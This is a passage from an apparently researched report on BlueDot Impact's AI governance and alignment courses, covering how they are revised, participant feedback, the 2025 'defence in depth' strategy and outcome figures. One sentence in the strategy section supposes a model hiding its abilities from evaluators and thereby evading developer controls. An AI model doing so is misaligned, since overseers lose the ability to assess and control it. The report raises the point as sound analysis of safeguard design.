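One participant in the early governance track wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that more than 95% of the value had come from the reading. The participant wanted to encourage people to study the curriculum on their own, not to criticise the discussions. The person who wrote the 2021 announcement had similarly suggested that a reader start on the most interesting parts straight away, because a six-month delay could matter to someone considering a career change.

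BlueDot reports the opposite experience. According to the 2024 course page, participants said they "really value" the live sessions for the facilitator, the activities and the relationships they formed. AI Safety Fundamentals used almost the same sentence to advertise the five-day edition, so the two statements should probably count as one piece of promotional evidence. In BlueDot Impact's review of the June 2024 alignment course, participants said the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the work.

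The main caveat to the 95% estimate is that it may overlook how discussions help participants keep up with the work. A participant who reads because their group meets on Thursday may credit everything they learn to the reading, although they would have read less without the meeting. The commenter also seems to have been confident about studying alone, which many applicants are not. The estimate is for an early round, before BlueDot redesigned its courses using research on learning. Surveys about discussions may be biased in their favour, because the people who answer are likely to be those who kept attending. None of these accounts compares people who joined a cohort with people who read the same syllabus alone.

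Self-study is a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants to learn about the field and will finish the readings without a deadline. BlueDot recommended it in 2023 to a prospective applicant who doubted their English was good enough for a discussion. Self-study offers much less to people who want contacts or need someone to challenge their reasoning. The closing exercise of the 2026 version depends on someone challenging the participant's reasoning, though BlueDot says this can be the discussion group, friends or Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

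## How revisions are decided and what is known about their effects

BlueDot Impact's staff adjust a course while it is running and make larger changes between rounds. They have described this process in detail only for the alignment course. In mid-2024 a team of five handled all of BlueDot's courses, so the governance course was probably revised in much the same way.

### Feedback while a course is running

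Adam Jones, who led the alignment course, published several reviews of the round that began in March 2024. Participants rated readings out of five on the course platform and could add comments. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) counted 8,400 ratings with an average of 4.27. The four least popular core texts still averaged 3.7 to 3.9. BlueDot removed one of them, an article about the chip maker Nvidia, and kept the other three because it lacked better texts on the same points.

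Ratings show whether participants liked a text, not whether they learned from it. Optional texts rarely had more than 20 recorded readers, so Jones concluded that the team should spend most of its effort on the core readings. If governance participants behaved the same way, few of them opened the 22 optional readings on risk in the 2024–25 version, and those readings broadened the course less than one would expect from their number.

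Some groups, called lead cohorts, met before the others, and staff reviewed recordings of their discussions and changed the session plans during the week. For example, the lead cohorts agreed too much in an activity where participants vote on where they stand on an issue, so staff tried different statements. Jones also found that discussions went better when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked people to criticise or judge it. The 2026 governance exercise, in which participants redesign a proposal after finding where it fails, fits this finding, though BlueDot has not linked the two.

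At the end of the round, BlueDot surveyed everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out. When asked what they had found most valuable, 63% of respondents mentioned the readings and exercises and 50% the group discussions. Jones gave no response rate, and the figures don't measure how much people learned. They are still better evidence about the discussions than the single forum comment that credited reading with more than 95% of the value.

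Staff did not act on every complaint. A few respondents disliked the emphasis on careers, but Jones kept it because helping people into high-impact careers is part of BlueDot's mission.

Technical faults limited what staff could learn from the March 2024 alignment course. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the platform lost or cut off many exercise answers, and that participants began to keep their work elsewhere. Jones often had to rely on general comments instead. For the next round, Jones expected to spend 70 to 80% less time on the curriculum, because five of the eight sessions would stay mostly the same. The alignment course was changing gradually, whereas BlueDot has twice replaced most of the governance syllabus.

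### The governance specialist's job

BlueDot puts a specialist in charge of each course. BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *AI Governance Specialist* (2023) lists the tasks for the first six months. The specialist would work with leading researchers and policymakers to decide the course's goals and narrative, then read new research and choose which papers and arguments participants should study. Facilitators would help improve the course based on feedback. The specialist would also run training for the UK government.

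By mid-2025 the job was broader. BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist* allots only 30% of the time to designing and running training, with another 30% for placing graduates in useful roles and tracking what they do, 20% for recruiting promising people, and 20% for working out what the field lacks. BlueDot wanted one to three specialists, each working independently on a different aspect of governance, and valued deep expertise in one area over broad knowledge. The syllabus will therefore depend a good deal on who gets the job.

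The advertisement gives the example of Luke Drago, a former participant who became the governance specialist. Drago redesigned the curriculum in his first month and later cut the course from 12 weeks to five. The advertisement gives no dates for either change, but BlueDot expected to make its first job offers in early August 2025, so the five-week format must have existed by that summer, before BlueDot hired any specialist through the advertisement. Drago most likely redesigned the 2024–25 version.

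### The 2025 strategy review

BlueDot was recruiting because it had decided to rebuild all its AI courses. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts, according to BlueDot, and convinced the staff that progress would not slow down. They reviewed the courses, which they judged "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

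The staff then interviewed more than 50 experts from the AI safety community and read published work on strategy. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, and how quickly the most advanced capabilities would reach bad actors. They also asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Experts most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over training and deployment, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised development and a more resilient society.

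BlueDot's answer was "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a containment vessel as well as backup cooling. BlueDot sorted most work on AI safety into five layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples of measures | Examples of people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Control of computing hardware, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts |
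| Detect | Find dangerous capabilities before they cause harm | Capability evaluations, model audits | Evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous systems under control | Alignment and control techniques | Alignment researchers, control engineers |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, crisis responders |
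| Adapt | Manage wider social change and spread prosperity | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, philosophers |

The scheme allowed BlueDot to train people without first settling which strategy was right. BlueDot argued that some safeguards will fail and nobody knows which, so the field needs people working on all of them. This argument is strongest if the layers are independent. A model that could hide its abilities from evaluators might also evade the controls that developers chose based on those evaluations, causing two layers to fail together. BlueDot acknowledged a different difficulty, that people disagree fiercely about how dangerous a system must be before each layer should apply.

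The interviews were a reasonable way to find out what the AI safety community thought it needed, but were less suited to testing assumptions most of that community shares, such as those about how fast AI will advance. BlueDot published the topics and the range of answers, but did not name the interviewees or report how many held each view.

The plan had three levels of courses. The first was a short introduction, The Future of AI, which was open to everyone. The second had four parallel courses on AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and "defensive engineering" (building resilient infrastructure and response systems). The third would be advanced programmes on particular problems. BlueDot began by looking for governance specialists, and planned to launch the four parallel courses first, from late 2025.

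### From the plan to the 2026 course

The new governance course launched roughly on schedule, but its six units don't follow the five layers. BlueDot had said that every layer needs governance, so there was no obvious reason to give each layer its own unit. Still, the course covers the layers unevenly. Participants study evaluations, which belong to detection, and international agreements, which belong to prevention, but do much less on withstanding attacks, which BlueDot had assigned mainly to defensive engineering.

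When BlueDot said its courses were not comprehensive enough, it was describing the whole set. With separate courses on strategy and technical safety, the governance course could leave more out, and the 2026 version has less on existing law and no introduction to machine learning. Leaving this material out makes sense for people who take several courses, but less sense for those who take only one.

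BlueDot Impact has been less consistent about the order of its courses. The plan put AGI Strategy and governance on the same level, but by July 2026 it was recommending AGI Strategy first. It returned to the plan when it dropped the entry rule for governance applicants. It also now invites a wider audience than the policymakers it had planned the course for.

The course was meant to cover corporate, national and international rules, but its coverage of international governance is still behind that plan. The international topic in the fifth unit was unfinished in late August 2026. AI Safety Montréal, an independent group, follows the September update in its *Frontier AI Governance course*, and its course page lists only two debates for that unit, on open-weight models and on slowing development. The international topic was therefore probably still missing after the update.

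### The alignment course's results in 2024

BlueDot Impact's most detailed published before-and-after figures are for the alignment course, where it compared the round that began in June 2024 with the March round.

| Measure | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Share of submitted projects with a high-quality rating | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |
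| Attendance at session 8 | 71% | 67% |

In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) defined a high-quality project as new, well-communicated work that was directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others.

The March attendance figure is uncertain. The later review gives 71%, but in the review of the March round, Jones reported that 74% of participants attended session 7, the last of the learning phase, and 54% attended session 8, the first of the project phase. BlueDot was probably comparing the last learning session in each round. If so, attendance fell by four to seven percentage points. BlueDot thought the likely cause was a new session on robustness, unlearning and control, which had made the course a week longer.

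Project completion rose after BlueDot made several changes that participants and facilitators had asked for. BlueDot kept people in the same cohorts for their projects, showed them good examples, and gave them templates for proposals and write-ups. It also had them set goals and give each other more feedback. Some of this probably helped, but comparing the two rounds is not enough to tell which changes did, or how much any of them contributed.

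At the same time, BlueDot hired project judges through a formal process for the first time, so part of the rise in quality could reflect different graders. It had previously relied on staff, facilitators and contacts. It also rewrote its application form and ran new advertisements, which may have brought in a different mix of people. The mix matters because in March, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. To separate the effects of these changes from those of the revisions, BlueDot would have needed a control group taking the old version at the same time.

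BlueDot ran one controlled test in the June round. It had time to comment on only about half of the project proposals, so it chose 41 at random and left the other 40 to the usual feedback from cohorts and facilitators. It expected at least a small benefit but found no significant difference. Participants submitted 78% of the projects that had received staff comments and 85% of the others, and the shares rated high-quality were 49% and 60%.

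With so few projects, the test could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published rates, staff comments could have raised the submission rate by about ten percentage points or lowered it by more than 20. The result is still a reason for caution in comparing the two rounds, because projects improved in June and someone looking only at the rounds might have given the staff's comments some of the credit.

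### What is known about governance participants

The alignment figures can't be used as estimates for the governance course. Many alignment participants did technical research, and some struggled with coding problems that someone writing a policy paper would not have. The two courses also attracted different people. In the March alignment round, professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions and undergraduates attended 5.9, so a course with more mid-career policy staff might have had better attendance. The current governance course has no project phase, so three of the four measures above no longer apply to it.

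BlueDot did apply one lesson to the governance course. Jones wrote that it had also kept governance cohorts together for their projects, apparently in the round that began in April 2024, contrary to that year's course page. An initial analysis suggested that more people then continued into the project phase, but Jones gave no numbers.

The published figures on the governance course are mostly about recruitment. BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)* reports that the August 2024 round received more than 1,100 applications. About 15% of accepted applicants came from paid advertising, which BlueDot was using for this course for the first time. An advertisement promoting the certificate attracted the cheapest responses on LinkedIn but had one of the lowest acceptance rates, so high demand is a poor measure of how many suitable people a course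 is reaching.

BlueDot Impact counted more than 600 governance graduates around the end of 2023. In early 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals offered 20 places in each round of the five-day edition, enough for 120 people across all six rounds.

No attendance rate, completion rate, count of submitted projects or career follow-up has been found for the governance course. BlueDot had some attendance data, since Jones referred to the course's attendance curve in July 2024 when discussing absences. In a companion review, however, Jones named a pandemics course as the only other course with confirmed attendance data. The two blog indexes that cover most of 2024 and April to November 2026 list no review of a governance round. The 2024 index, BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts*, does include a follow-up of people who took the alignment course in 2022, in which the share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%.

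The nearest figure on careers covers all of BlueDot's courses, including those on biosecurity and alignment. In 2025 BlueDot Impact estimated that about 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs" at organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The estimate doesn't show how many already had such jobs or would have found them anyway. The course page has a few individual stories, such as that of Matthew Bradbury, an economist who became an AI risk analyst in the British government and called the course his first step into AI safety. These stories show that the course can help someone change career, but not how often it does.

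### Outside judgements and adaptations

Michael Aird's endorsement of the reading list carries some weight because he also recommended the list to new staff on his research team, according to the testimonial on the *AI Governance Course* page. But the endorsement dates from 2024 or earlier, and BlueDot has since replaced most of the readings.

*Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance*, a spring 2024 guide by a newcomer to the field, recommended the course to people who had a background in policy or technical AI, or who had already read something more basic. For people still deciding whether to enter the field, it suggested a career guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. BlueDot has since moved towards the audience described in the guide by dropping its introductory units, although it also welcomes undecided people on its current page.

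Other groups use or recommend BlueDot's material. AI Safety Montréal is using the September 2026 syllabus for a free course of six Tuesday evenings that began on 17 November. It kept BlueDot's units but planned for 12 people to meet in person for three hours, an hour longer than BlueDot's online sessions. Another group has based an introductory course on BlueDot's policy curriculum, and the organisers of a Canadian governance course recommend that applicants take BlueDot's first. These choices show that other teachers trust the material, though a free, ready-made syllabus also saves them a lot of work.

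The makers of an eight-week follow-on policy course were more critical of introductory programmes in general. They found that many people finished these programmes understanding the basics but had no clear next step and lacked the depth to deal with international regulation or geopolitics. They were promoting their own course, but BlueDot seems to have seen a similar need. Its 2025 plan included advanced programmes, and it wanted its governance specialist to spend as much time placing graduates as designing and running courses.
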